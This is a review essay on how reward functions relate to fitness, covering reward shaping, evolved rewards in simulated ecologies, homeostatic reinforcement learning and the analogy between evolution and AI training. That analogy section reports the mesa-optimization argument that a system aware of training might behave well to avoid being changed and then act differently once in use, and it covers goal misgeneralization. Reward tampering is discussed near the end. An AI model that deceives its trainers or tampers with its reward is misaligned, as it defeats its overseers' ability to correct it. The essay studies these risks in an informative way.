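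*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that learn a value for each action in each state. One receives the shaping reward, while the other instead starts with each state's potential added to its value estimates. If both have the same experiences, they make identical corrections to their estimates, and under most common rules for choosing actions they behave identically. For such agents, shaping has the same effect as starting with better estimates, which experience gradually replaces.

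Singh and colleagues argue that intrinsic rewards have to last longer than that. In the version of the boxes world where food comes late, a good first guess about opening boxes would have to last through 10,000 steps without food. Shaping would not help the foraging bird either, because it needed a reward that changed the best plan. The bird works out the best plan in its model at every step, and a potential doesn't change which plan is best, so the bird would keep visiting the empty corridor.

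Shaping can help an agent that looks only a short way ahead. Suppose there is no discounting and each state's potential is its reproductive value. The shaping reward for a meal is then the increase in the vole's expected future offspring, which in the earlier example was 1 for the hungry vole and 0.2 for the well-fed one. Dying brings a negative reward equal to the number of offspring the vole could still have expected. A vole that looked one step ahead would always make the best choice, but only because whoever set the potentials had already worked out the consequences.

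### What an ill-informed animal should value

The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels came to a similar conclusion without simulating any learning. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people care about food and sex if descendants are all that counts in evolution. In their model, an agent decides once whether to accept an option, such as a meal. Its chance of success, which we will take to be breeding, is p if it accepts and q if it refuses. It values success at 1 and the act of eating at y. If δ is its own estimate of p − q, it eats when

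y + δ > 0

The value of y that leads to the most success satisfies

average of (p − q) when δ = −y is 0

The agent should be undecided exactly when eating and refusing are equally good on average. If it judges such cases correctly, the best y is 0 and it should value only success. If it misjudges them, a nonzero y, meaning a taste or distaste for eating, can correct the error.

Suppose a vole sees exactly how dangerous it is to fetch a piece of food, so it knows p, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it stays hungry, its chance of breeding is always 1/3, but its estimate of that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best value to place on eating, y, is 1/3. A vole that values only breeding breeds 50% of the time, and one that also values eating at 1/3 breeds 52.5% of the time. With perfect information it would breed 55.6% of the time, so valuing food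 recovers a little under half of the breeding success lost to the imperfect estimate.

This vole eats too little because it overestimates its chances without food, which it guesses to be 1/2 on average. But Samuelson and Swinkels give an example in which the agent's estimates of both chances are right on average and the best y is still not zero. The best y depends on the error in close cases, because a small change in y affects only those decisions.

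The reward for an act therefore need not reflect how much the act contributes to fitness. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it does not also need to like courtship. But an act may need a very strong reward if it is nearly always right and the animal has poor information about the exceptions. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds.

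They argue that selection can adjust a taste much more easily than it can supply knowledge. If some people like carrots slightly more than others, selection can favour the taste that improves fitness without anyone knowing about vitamin A. To represent this constraint, they assume that the agent uses a single rule to interpret all its information. They concede that this is unrealistic, but their conclusion requires only that an animal have fewer rules than the kinds of situation it meets.

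The best reward may depend on options the agent turns down. Suppose people judge the dangers of a hunt well but are poor at judging when they can afford to skip a meal. A strong taste for steak would keep them from skipping meals, but it would also send them on hunts they rightly consider too dangerous. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest combining a moderate taste for steak with discomfort at leaving one uneaten. The discomfort arises only when the steak is already there.

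They also cite a related argument by Arthur Robson about animals that must learn which foods are good for them. Animals give birth too rarely to learn much from the outcomes. Suppose a vole's litter survives with probability 0.6 if she ate one kind of seed and 0.5 if she ate another. If she raises one litter on each, then prefers the seed with the better result and chooses at random after a tie, she will pick the better seed only 55% of the time. If the better seed also contains more of a nutrient she can taste, a liking for that taste gives her evidence at every meal about which seed is better.

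### How far the experiments reach

The researchers chose the environments, the learners and the features on which rewards could depend. They included a reward for neglected actions because they expected it to help the foraging bird, so the search confirmed this and found good weights. They also set the rate at which boxes closed so that running between them would be worthwhile. These experiments therefore show that a fitness-based reward can be much worse than another reward, but not how often this happens.

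The foraging result is extreme partly because the bird's way of exploring suits its environment poorly. The bird stops exploring at random once its model predicts a worm somewhere, but the next worm never appears where the bird last ate. An agent that moves entirely at random eats more than fifty times as many worms, so occasional random moves would probably have got the bird unstuck, even with the same reward.

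The optimal reward is guaranteed to do at least as well as the fitness-based one only on average over the environments used in the search. In any one of those environments, or in a new one, it may do worse. If hawks moved into the corridors, a bird that loved neglected places might die sooner than one that waited by an empty corridor. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem by choosing the reward whose agents do best outside the environments in which they trained. Averaging is also the wrong way to combine fitness across good and bad years that affect a whole lineage at once, as the example of the annual plants showed.

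Searching for a better reward function takes a lot of computing time. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) points out that earlier work had ignored this, and asks whether an agent with limited computing time should spend some of it on the search. Its agent has two parts, one that chooses reward functions and one that plans how to earn the reward. The paper reports that this agent did better than one that spent all its time planning, both in small worlds built to test the idea and in the board game Othello. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) had already introduced a method for improving the reward during the agent's life.

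In animals, evolution searches for good reward functions over many generations, and animals with worse ones tend to leave fewer offspring. A vole inherits the resulting reward function, so it doesn't have to search for one itself. If conditions have changed, though, that reward function suits its ancestors' environments better than its own.

### Do stronger learners still need other rewards?

If learners need other rewards because of their own limits, stronger learners should need them less. The planning experiment supports this, since the advantage of other rewards disappeared at depth 8. But its world was so small that eight steps were enough to reach any worm.

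Researchers still search for reward functions to train much more capable systems. *R^2E* (2026) uses a language model to write candidate rewards for agents in complex simulated environments. It selects among these rewards using the score on the actual task, which the learning agent never receives. Singh and colleagues' framework works the same way, with fitness in place of the task score.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a more direct method than trying out whole rewards. The designer calculates how a small change in the reward would alter the learner's next update, and how that would affect performance on the real task. The designer then adjusts the reward in the direction that improves performance most. The best reward therefore depends on what the learner is ready to learn at that point.

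The need for such rewards seems to vary with the task. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trained one system to propose rewards for other agents, which solved mathematics problems or carried out tasks in simulated environments. The proposed rewards improved in both cases and were better than those found by random search. In mathematics, most of the benefit came from rewarding a correct final answer. In the tasks that required a series of actions, the system kept exploring a wider range of rewards.

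Some recent work has deliberately gone back to the plain reward. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains language models to improve over repeated attempts at a task and rewards them only for the number of successes. It ignores any intermediate rewards the environment offers, partly to stop the models from exploiting those rewards without completing the task. A count of successes has the same form as a count of births. But a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge from earlier training and can make many attempts, so it is closer to Samuelson and Swinkels' well-informed agent than to a newborn vole.

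None of these studies measures how the gap between the fitness-based reward and the best one changes as the same learner becomes stronger. More computing power alone would not close this gap for every animal. In the boxes world with late food, even a perfect reasoner receives the same fitness-based reward for everything it does in the first half of its life, so it would practise opening boxes only if it already expected food to appear in them later.

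## Reward functions produced by evolution

Singh and colleagues chose between reward functions by giving each simulated life a fitness score. Natural selection works without a score, and some researchers have built simulated worlds that also lack one. They write rules for energy, birth and death, let agents inherit reward functions with mutations, and observe which reward functions evolve.

### An early simulation

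David Ackley and Michael Littman described one of the first such worlds in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, trees to shelter in and carnivores to avoid. Each agent inherited two networks. The evaluation network turned what the agent sensed into a number for how good its situation was, and stayed the same for life. The action network chose what to do and changed as the agent learned. If the number rose after an action, the agent became more likely to repeat that action in similar situations, so the evaluation network served as an inherited reward function. Agents with enough energy reproduced, and agents that starved or met a carnivore could die.

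Populations that both evolved and learned tended to last longer than populations that did only one. Learning alone also did better than evolution alone. One likely reason is that a good goal is easier to inherit than good behaviour, since an agent born with a liking for plants can learn what to do in many different places, while inborn behaviour has to be right for each place.

In one long-lived population, selection at first preserved the genes for valuing plants. Later, agents approached plants from birth, and selection preserved the genes for that behaviour instead. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, in which a learned behaviour gives an inborn version time to evolve. Once the behaviour is inborn, it depends less on the reward that first reinforced it, so mutations to that reward have little effect on fitness.

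### Evolved rewards for food and movement

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulates round agents that push themselves around a walled, flat world and eat by touching food. A new piece of food appears about every 50 steps, up to a limit of 100 pieces. Each piece gives 1 unit of energy. An agent uses 0.001 units per step to stay alive, or 0.002 to 0.003 in total when it moves. A moving agent therefore has to eat about once every 330 to 500 steps to keep its energy constant.

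An agent's risk of dying in each step depends on its energy and its age:

risk of dying = κ / (1 + a × exp(b × energy)) + c × exp(d × age)

where κ, a, b, c and d are fixed positive numbers. The first term falls as energy rises, and the second grows with age. The chance of having a child rises with energy along an S-shaped curve. One parent is enough. It gives the child 40% of its energy, and the child appears nearby if there is room.

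The reward function has two parts:

reward = w₁ × food eaten + 0.01 × w₂ × force used to move

A child inherits the weights w₁ and w₂ from its parent with random changes, most of them small and a few large. It inherits nothing that its parent learned, because its neural network starts out random. Agents receive no reward for giving birth or surviving. In the first generation, both weights were close to zero, so those agents received almost no reward for anything.

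Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. Among the last 5,000 agents in each run, the weight on food was nearly always positive and usually above 4. The weight on movement was slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in the other two. When the researchers applied the same mutations without selection, the weights at first stayed mostly near zero and later scattered towards extreme values of both signs. The consistently positive weight on food therefore resulted from selection.

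Penalizing movement saves energy, so it is surprising that two runs evolved a strong reward for it. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this reward gets newborn agents moving before they have found any food. This is plausible because the average agent lived for about 6,300 steps and updated its network every 1,024 steps, so it had only about six chances to learn. But the same reward could make an experienced agent waste energy, so they propose letting rewards change with age.

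They also varied the size of the world and the location of the food, without changing the rate at which new food appeared:

| World | Average lifetime in steps | Food eaten per step | Evolved weight on food | Evolved weight on movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,310 | 0.0010 | Strongly positive | Slightly negative or strongly positive |
| Larger | 5,718 | 0.0008 | Positive | Either sign, a little lower than baseline |
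| Smaller | 120,668 | 0.0045 | Slightly positive | No clear direction |
| Food clustered in the centre | 74,318 | 0.0039 | Little evolved | Little evolved |
| Food cluster moving between corners | 6,794 | 0.00096 | Similar to baseline | Mostly negative |

Where food was easy to find, agents with poorly suited rewards also survived and bred, so selection on the rewards was weak. Agents in the smaller world lived about 19 times as long as those in the baseline, so the same number of steps probably contained fewer generations. This may be another reason their rewards changed so little.

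When the researchers added a food worth only 0.2 units, its reward weight ranged from negative to positive, even though eating it always gave agents energy. A dislike of poor food may help agents look for better food. It is harder to explain in this way why agents in most runs evolved a positive reward for poisonous food, since eating it lost them energy. Their larger reward for normal food was apparently enough to keep them alive. Selection corrected the reward that mattered most but constrained the others only weakly, so one cannot infer what is good for an agent from what it finds rewarding.

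The rules for energy, birth and death determined which of these agents would be fit, although nobody wrote a fitness function for them. The researchers chose those rules so that populations would survive. When they doubled the energy that agents used just to stay alive, nine populations in ten died out within about a million steps.

### Fear and company

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) added predators that also learn and evolve. Each agent's reward now included inherited weights on its closeness to the nearest visible prey and the nearest visible predator. Prey with a negative weight on predators fear them, in the sense that seeing one nearby lowers their reward. A positive weight on other prey makes seeing them nearby rewarding.

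Fear of predators was the more common trait among prey in three of the five runs. In the other two, most prey had a positive weight on predators and also a strong liking for company. The researchers suggest that living in groups reduced each animal's need to avoid predators. In one run, the prey split about halfway through into a lineage that stayed in groups and a more solitary one that avoided predators more strongly. The two lineages had quite different reward functions, yet they coexisted for millions of steps before the more fearful one became the larger.

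When predators had wider mouths, which made hunting easier, prey evolved more fear and a stronger liking for company. A shortage of food made prey more solitary. With extra food, more predators survived and there were slightly fewer prey. Most of these prey had a positive reward weight on predators.

The researchers then replaced the predators with fixed pits that took 10 units of energy from an agent on contact. In all five runs they reported, the weight on seeing a pit became positive, so the agents evolved a liking for pits rather than a fear of them. Uneaten food had collected around the pits, which made a pit a sign of food. A well-fed agent could also survive several falls, so approaching pits was often worth the risk.

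Predators with the widest mouths mostly evolved a negative reward for eating. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this restraint kept predators from wiping out their prey. But a predator that ate more than its neighbours would normally also breed more, so a benefit to the whole population doesn't explain why restraint would spread. The researchers also left out a run in which greedy predators died out after the prey population crashed, which makes restraint look more common than it would with that run included. Chance may have played a large part too, since there were only about 20 predators at a time and they went through about 50 generations, compared with nearly 500 for the prey.

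### Changing how rewards evolve

Random mutation is a slow way to change a reward function. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) tests a faster method called Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation (RULE), which uses a mother's experience to adjust the rewards her offspring inherit. Each simulated animal inherits a weight for each kind of reward, such as food, births or coins, and an expectation of how much of that reward it should have collected by a given age. When a mother gives birth, RULE compares her total for each reward with the expectation. Her offspring inherit a higher weight on coins if she has collected more than expected, and a lower weight if she has collected fewer.

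On its own, this rule would strengthen any habit, good or bad. It becomes useful because animals with harmful habits have fewer offspring to inherit their adjustments. Bailey tested it with coins that were rewarding but useless, and that took up time animals needed for eating and mating. He steadily raised the supply of coins, well past the level that had always killed populations in earlier tests. All 80 populations with fixed rewards died out, including those that kept learning or whose bodies evolved. With RULE, and without bodily evolution, 18 of 22 populations survived. In those 18, the average weight on coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04.

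Selection in this experiment acted on differences in the mothers' experience rather than on random mutations. All the animals shared one policy, so a mother's adjustments worked mainly by shifting what the whole population learned. Bailey compares this to a majority vote. He did not test a population whose reward weights mutated at random, so the experiment does not show that RULE works better than ordinary mutation. He also chose the starting weights himself, including a reward of 1 for each birth.

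A designer can also keep the reward fixed and let other traits evolve. In *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026), agents receive their change in energy as a reward, plus 0.2 for a birth and minus 0.5 for running out of energy. They inherit estimates of how rewarding each action is, but not the reward function. Even with the bonus for births, this reward differs from fitness, because dividing can bring an agent immediate reward while repeated division harms the population.

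Evolution can even remove the reward from learning. In *Breaching the Bottleneck*, Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) gave agents ten steps to reach a target. Each agent saw the target's position rotated by an unknown angle, so it had to learn how its movements related to what it saw. After each attempt, it received a reward of 1 minus its remaining distance from the target. But an agent can work out the angle without a reward, by moving and watching how the target seems to shift. Mutations could add connections that changed the agent's network in response to such observations.

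Over the generations, these connections completely replaced reinforcement learning. The final agents scored above 0.9 within five attempts, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needed more than 3,000 attempts to do well. But populations that started without reinforcement learning evolved no useful learning in 1,500 generations. Learning from reward seems to have identified what was worth learning, and evolution then produced a faster way to learn it. However, some mutations copied the results of a parent's learning, which ordinary genetic mutations cannot do.

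Arnold and colleagues wrote a fitness function that selected agents by their average lifetime reward. The reward therefore still determined which agents bred after it had stopped affecting what they learned. An animal may likewise learn something important for its fitness without being rewarded for it.

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, use a language model to write reward functions as short computer programs. They train a separate policy on each reward, then test every policy on every reward. A reward survives if the policy trained on it scores higher on it than every other policy and than random behaviour. This selects for rewards that an agent can learn from and that produce behaviour the other rewards do not. One evolved reward led an agent to gallop backwards in a simulated body built for running forwards. The method is a good way to produce varied skills, but it does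 not model energy, birth or death, so it provides no evidence about which rewards would help an animal leave descendants.

### Human motives and fitness

Human motives evolved in conditions that have since changed. A taste for sugar led our ancestors to ripe fruit and honey, which supplied energy when food was often scarce. Now that sweets are cheap, the same taste leads many people to eat more sugar than is good for them. People also make sweeteners that satisfy the taste but supply almost no energy. The taste responds to a chemical sign of energy, much as the simulated agents responded to the pits with food around them.

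Contraception is a clearer example of lost fitness than sugar, because much of the illness sugar contributes to comes after people have had their children. For most of human history, people who wanted sex and became attached to their babies usually had descendants, whether or not they had wanted any, so there was little need for a separate desire to have as many descendants as possible. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, and many couples use it to have fewer children than they could raise.

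These couples use contraception because they know that it prevents births. The simulated bird that kept returning to an empty corridor was different, because it would have eaten more if it had understood its world better. Understanding evolution does not make people want more descendants. A man whose only aim was to spread his genes would donate sperm as often as clinics allowed, but very few men do.

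Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, objects that humans are a great success in evolutionary terms. There are more than eight billion of us, far more than any other species of ape. Many people also want children for their own sake and go to great trouble and expense to have them. On this view, human motives may not be aimed at fitness, but they have stayed close enough to it as humans developed farming, cities and industry.

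The number of people alive measures how well the species has done, whereas selection compares individuals within it. Much of the growth in population also came from falling child mortality, and birth rates have since dropped. In more than half of the world's countries, women now have fewer than about 2.1 children each on average, the rate that would keep the population constant without migration. At an average of 1.5, each generation is almost 30% smaller than the one before.

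But modern contraception has existed for only a few generations, and selection may still respond. If people inherit part of their desire for children, those with a stronger desire will leave more descendants, and the desire will become more common. Motives can serve fitness well for a very long time without being aimed at it, so the objection is correct on that point. But it does not show that people value fitness itself, and the contraception example requires only that they do not.

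### The comparison with AI training

Selection for fitness produced people who value other things, and some AI safety researchers see this as a warning about AI training. Developers train an AI system by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it does better by some measure, such as a reward. This might likewise produce a system that values something other than the reward or the purpose its developers had in mind.

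Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the measure that training improves the base objective. If the trained system itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, they call that goal the mesa-objective. The two objectives can lead to the same behaviour in every training situation but different behaviour elsewhere. Humans are their main illustration, with fitness as the base objective and human desires as mesa-objectives.

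They also explain why a substitute goal may have an advantage in training. An infant that valued only the spread of its genes would have to work out how a hurt toe might affect its future descendants. Pain leads an infant to protect the toe with much less computation. A substitute can therefore produce better behaviour than the true objective would, as in the simulations of Singh and colleagues.

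Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that the goals produced by training will be very hard to predict. For example, someone who knew only that our ancestors survived by finding energy-rich food would be very unlikely to predict that we would make calorie-free sweeteners. They expect an AI far more capable than people to have similarly surprising preferences, and to pursue them in ways that kill people.

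Reinforcement learning provides an example that does not rely on evolution. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in a video game to reach a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned a goal that matched the reward only while the coin was in its usual place. The experiment shows that training can produce the wrong goal, but not how often this would happen with a more capable system trained in varied conditions.

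### Objections to the comparison

The critics say the comparison matches AI training with the wrong process. Kanagawa and Doya's simulations contain two processes that could be compared with AI training. Births and deaths changed the inherited reward functions over hundreds of generations, while reinforcement learning changed each agent's neural network during its life.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that AI training resembles learning within a lifetime. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which set up its rewards and ways of learning, whereas training directly adjusts the weights that produce a system's behaviour. Pope therefore attributes people's love of ice cream to ordinary learning, in which they ate it and their brains rewarded them. Developers who did not want an AI to like ice cream could avoid rewarding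 it for eating ice cream.

Alex Turner accepts part of the warning. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward strengthens the patterns of thought that led to it, and that an agent need not come to value the reward itself. But he rejects human evolution as evidence about which values a trained system will have. People learn most of their concepts after birth, and Turner doubts that genes can refer to these concepts directly. If so, selection had no simple way to make people value inclusive fitness, and their not valuing it is weak evidence about what a system will learn from rewards it actually receives.

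Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's reward system might inform the design of safe AI, also compares learning within a lifetime to AI training. He finds the comparison useful for thinking about the design of innate rewards. He expects future AI systems to learn more like brains do, with developers writing the reward function, which genes provide in people. In his account, the human reward function depends mainly on the hypothalamus and brainstem, and other parts of the brain learn from it. It leads to compassion and respect for social norms, at least in some people some of the time. Byrnes wants to find out how it does this and whether something similar would work in a machine.

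He does not find this version of the comparison reassuring. He thinks that a powerful agent with the wrong reward function would not care whether people lived or died, and that nobody yet knows the right one. For example, a penalty for bad behaviour is in practice a penalty for getting caught, because the reward function can respond only to what it detects. He also distinguishes the reward function from the agent's goals, because the agent learns its goals from the reward.

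### The premises in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on whether training is more like selection or more like learning. If it is more like learning, the relevant evidence is how experiences of reward shape people's values, and this evidence is mixed. People often come to like what has rewarded them, such as ice cream. But they also refuse drugs they expect to be intensely pleasant, and people with similar upbringings can have very different values. Comparing training to learning therefore removes the argument from contraception, but it does not show that developers can choose a system's values by choosing its rewards.

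Our ancestors had no concept of gene copies, so they could not have had spreading them as an explicit goal. A language model trained on human writing, by contrast, has encountered descriptions of most goals its developers might have. The critics can argue that this makes it easier for training to give the model the right goal. The other side can reply that understanding a goal is different from adopting it, since biologists understand fitness and still use contraception.

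The two sides also disagree about how much testing and correction can help. The human taste for sugar evolved before supermarkets existed, so selection could not act on its effects there. Developers can put a system in new situations, look for unwanted behaviour and retrain it, but this helps only if the tests reveal the problem in time. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a system that understood it was in training might behave well to avoid being changed, then behave differently once in use. Human evolution provides little evidence about whether ordinary training would produce such a system.

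Finally, they disagree about how much a mismatch would grow as a system became more capable. Cannell's argument gives some reason for optimism, because human motives have kept producing many descendants through enormous changes in technology. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that people could not easily separate sex from reproduction until they invented reliable contraception, and they expect a more capable AI to find many more ways to satisfy its own preferences without serving its developers' purpose.

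## Rewards for keeping the body in balance

The agents in Kanagawa and Doya's simulated world inherited a fixed reward for each piece of food, so a meal gave the same reward to a well-fed agent as to a starving one. Animals work harder for food when they are hungry. A reward function can reproduce this behavior if it depends on the state of the body as well as the meal.

Bodies keep their temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow ranges, which biologists call homeostasis. In 1943 Clark Hull built a theory of motivation on this idea, in which a bodily deficit creates a drive, such as hunger, and animals learn to repeat whatever reduces it. Drive reduction was the dominant theory of motivation for about two decades. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) turned drive reduction into a reward function.

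### Reward as a fall in drive

Each bodily variable has a current level h and a set point h*, the level that is ideal for the animal. The drive D measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where n and m are fixed numbers, with n > m > 1. The reward for an event is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D before − D after

Let n = 4 and m = 2. If energy is the only variable out of balance, the drive is the square of its distance from the set point. Suppose a meal raises a vole's energy by 3 units:

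| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units below the set point | 100 | 49 | 51 |
| 2 units below | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| At the set point | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| 1 unit above | 1 | 16 | −15 |

The meal gives a reward of 51 to the hungry vole and only 3 to the nearly full one, which ends up slightly past its set point. Eating beyond the set point brings a punishment that grows with the distance from it. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) also derives this property.

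Under this formula, one need reduces the reward for meeting another. If the hungry vole is also 10 units short of water, the same meal lowers its drive from about 141 to 111, so the reward falls from 51 to 30. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to the finding that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. The formula also makes a hungry animal cautious. A certain meal of 3 units gives a reward of 51, while an even chance of 6 units or nothing gives 42 on average.

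### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin proved that the behaviour that earns the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps the body closest to its set points over time. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on the drives after each step. The return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice, first as a loss and one step later as a slightly smaller gain. If the path ends at the set point, collecting the terms gives

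return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The sum in the second bracket is the total discounted deviation from the set points. The animal cannot change D₀, so it maximises its return by making this sum as small as possible.

The proof requires a discount factor below 1. Suppose a vole starts with a drive of 100. It can eat at once, which lowers the drive to 49 and then to 0, or wander off first, which raises it to 144 before it falls to 0. At γ = 0.9 the returns are 95.1 and 85.6, so eating at once is better. At γ = 1 both returns are 100, because a later fall in drive makes up for any rise.

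Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason animals discount the future. However, discounting is necessary here only because the reward depends on changes in drive. An agent that received a penalty equal to its drive at every step would have a reason to stay balanced even without discounting.

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) connects the homeostatic reward to the shaping rewards of Ng and colleagues. If the potential of each state is minus its drive, D, the shaping reward for a step is D before − γ × D after. The homeostatic reward is this shaping reward minus a penalty of (1 − γ) × D after. Shaping does not change which policy is best, so only the penalty makes the agent prefer stability.

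The proof also assumes that every path ends at the set point, and an animal's death can break this assumption. Suppose a vole at its set point gets hungry, which raises its drive from 0 to 9, and then eats, which returns the drive to 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is −9 + 0.9 × 9 = −0.9. If a hawk kills the vole before it gets hungry and no reward follows death, the return is 0, which is higher than if the vole had survived and eaten.

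A designer can correct this by treating death as a state with a very large drive. The size of that drive determines how much danger the vole will accept for a meal. In the foraging models of McNamara and colleagues, the right amount of danger depends on how many offspring the vole can still expect to have, which its bodily variables alone do not determine.

### Anticipation and taste

Hull's critics objected that animals sometimes move away from a set point before anything has disturbed it. In one experiment, rats received alcohol every day after a distinctive signal. Alcohol lowers body temperature, and the rats became colder at first, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. When the signal came without alcohol, their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

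Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could start warming up at the signal or do nothing. It learned to warm up because this reduced its total deviation over the following hours. The theory can also explain why animals seek nutrients before they urgently need them. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* notes this habit too.

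Digestion raises another problem because a meal changes the body long after the animal has eaten it. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals estimate a meal's effect from its taste and smell. The proposal fits an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to work for water they could drink, but not for water that went directly into their stomachs. The water satisfied thirst either way, so relief from thirst was not enough to teach the animals to work for it. The proposal also explains why animals like saccharin, which tastes as if it contained energy.

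They also use taste to explain overeating, by adding a bonus T to the reward for very tasty food, whatever the animal's needs. With the squared drive used above, the bonus changes the reward for a meal of K units as much as raising the set point by T/(2K) would. If T is 12 and K is 3, the vole behaves as though its set point were 2 units higher, and a meal at the true set point brings a reward of 3 instead of −9. This describes overeating, but the bonus is an extra assumption, and the proof no longer holds with it.

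### Homeostatic reward as a stand-in for fitness

A reward for keeping the body in balance gives an animal feedback all day long, which is an advantage over a reward for births. The animal can even learn to avoid dangerous states without visiting them. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent started 30 units from its set point and knew nothing about which states were good. In a million steps, it was never more than 40 units away. Each step outwards brought a punishment, so the agent turned back long before it reached an extreme. However, the agent moved only one unit at a time, whereas a hawk or a poisonous berry can kill an animal without any such warning.

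The drive can also track survival if it rises as the animal's condition becomes more dangerous. Yoshida and colleagues report an argument that its properties are compatible with the survival curves ecologists measure. But maximising the homeostatic reward doesn't always maximise the chance of survival. If the hungry vole will starve tonight unless it gains 6 units, only the gamble gives it any chance, yet the certain 3 has the higher expected reward. Experiments have not supported the survival model's prediction that birds gamble in this situation, so the homeostatic reward may describe real animals better here.

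Like Yoshida's reward for survival, this reward does not account for reproduction. A nursing mother draws on her own reserves to make milk, which moves her away from her set point and lowers her reward. Keramati and Gutkin accept that stability is a means to reproduction and that parents sometimes sacrifice their own stability. They also accept that their theory covers only rewards for which the body has a matching regulatory system.

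Yoshida and colleagues suggest extending the theory to social life. They cite evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus, a brain region that regulates hunger and thirst, also track social contact, and that hunger changes how animals care for their young. A modeller could add a need for company or for offspring, but would have to choose its set point and its importance relative to food.

A homeostatic reward describes the level an animal tries to maintain, but fitness is needed to explain why it maintains that level, even for energy. In the winter models of McNamara and Houston, the best amount of fat for a small bird varies with its circumstances, so a bird with a fixed set point would carry too much fat in some conditions and too little in others. Keramati and Gutkin leave evolution to determine the set points, along with the parameters n and m.

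The theory also fits some behaviour poorly. Singh and colleagues note that drive theory declined partly because researchers found that animals eagerly eat food that does nothing for their bodily needs, and prefer some foods to others even when they are not hungry. An added reward for taste can account for this. It is harder to explain why hungry rats explore instead of eating, because the motive to explore seems to be built in rather than learned from finding food.

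Yoshida and colleagues recommend combining homeostatic reward with a separate reward for exploring. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) also treats the two rewards as complementary, because bodily needs still guide an agent when there is nothing new to discover.

### Reducing the drive without meeting the need

An animal can also lower its drive, or trigger its reward, without getting what its body needs. Singh and colleagues recount that animals with no bodily deficit will work enthusiastically for electrical stimulation of the brain. In artificial agents, researchers call the equivalent behaviour reward tampering: the agent raises its reward by changing the signal or its inputs rather than by doing what the designer wanted to encourage. It might rewrite its reward function or change the measurements that go into it.

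A homeostatic reward has an upper limit, which might seem to make it safe from tampering. An agent cannot relieve more drive than it has. If more drive builds up later, the agent loses at least as much reward from the build-up as it gains by relieving it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether this limit protects a learning agent.

The agent lived on a small grid where it had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It received up to 1 point for reaching the goal, and more the sooner it got there. It also had needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75. Metoyer trained a new agent in each run for two million steps, using a standard learning algorithm, PPO.

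In some runs, one action had no effect except to reset all three needs to zero. 71 of 80 agents learned to solve the task without the reset, compared with 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, 20 of 20 agents learned without the reset and 0 of 20 with it.

The agents that failed to reach the goal also failed to maximise their reward. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75 in total, however often it resets its needs. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the grid and found that in every layout an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting once or twice and still going to the goal. The failed agents earned about half as much. Their behaviour stayed almost random, and they used the reset on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent that chose all its actions at random.

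Metoyer suggests that an agent acting almost at random resets its needs often enough to collect nearly all the homeostatic reward. The agent then has little more of that reward to gain, and the frequent small rewards for resetting its needs may outweigh the rare reward for reaching the goal. This is plausible, but Metoyer did not test it.

For one setting of the algorithm, Metoyer also trained agents on the task reward alone, and 11 of 20 solved the task. Adding a reward for keeping needs in balance raised this to 20 of 20 when agents could not reset their needs, but lowered it to 1 of 20 when they could. With a penalty of 0.1 points per reset, agents solved the task in all 20 runs, but with a penalty of 0.01 they solved it in only 3. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep resetting under the larger penalty and mostly fail.

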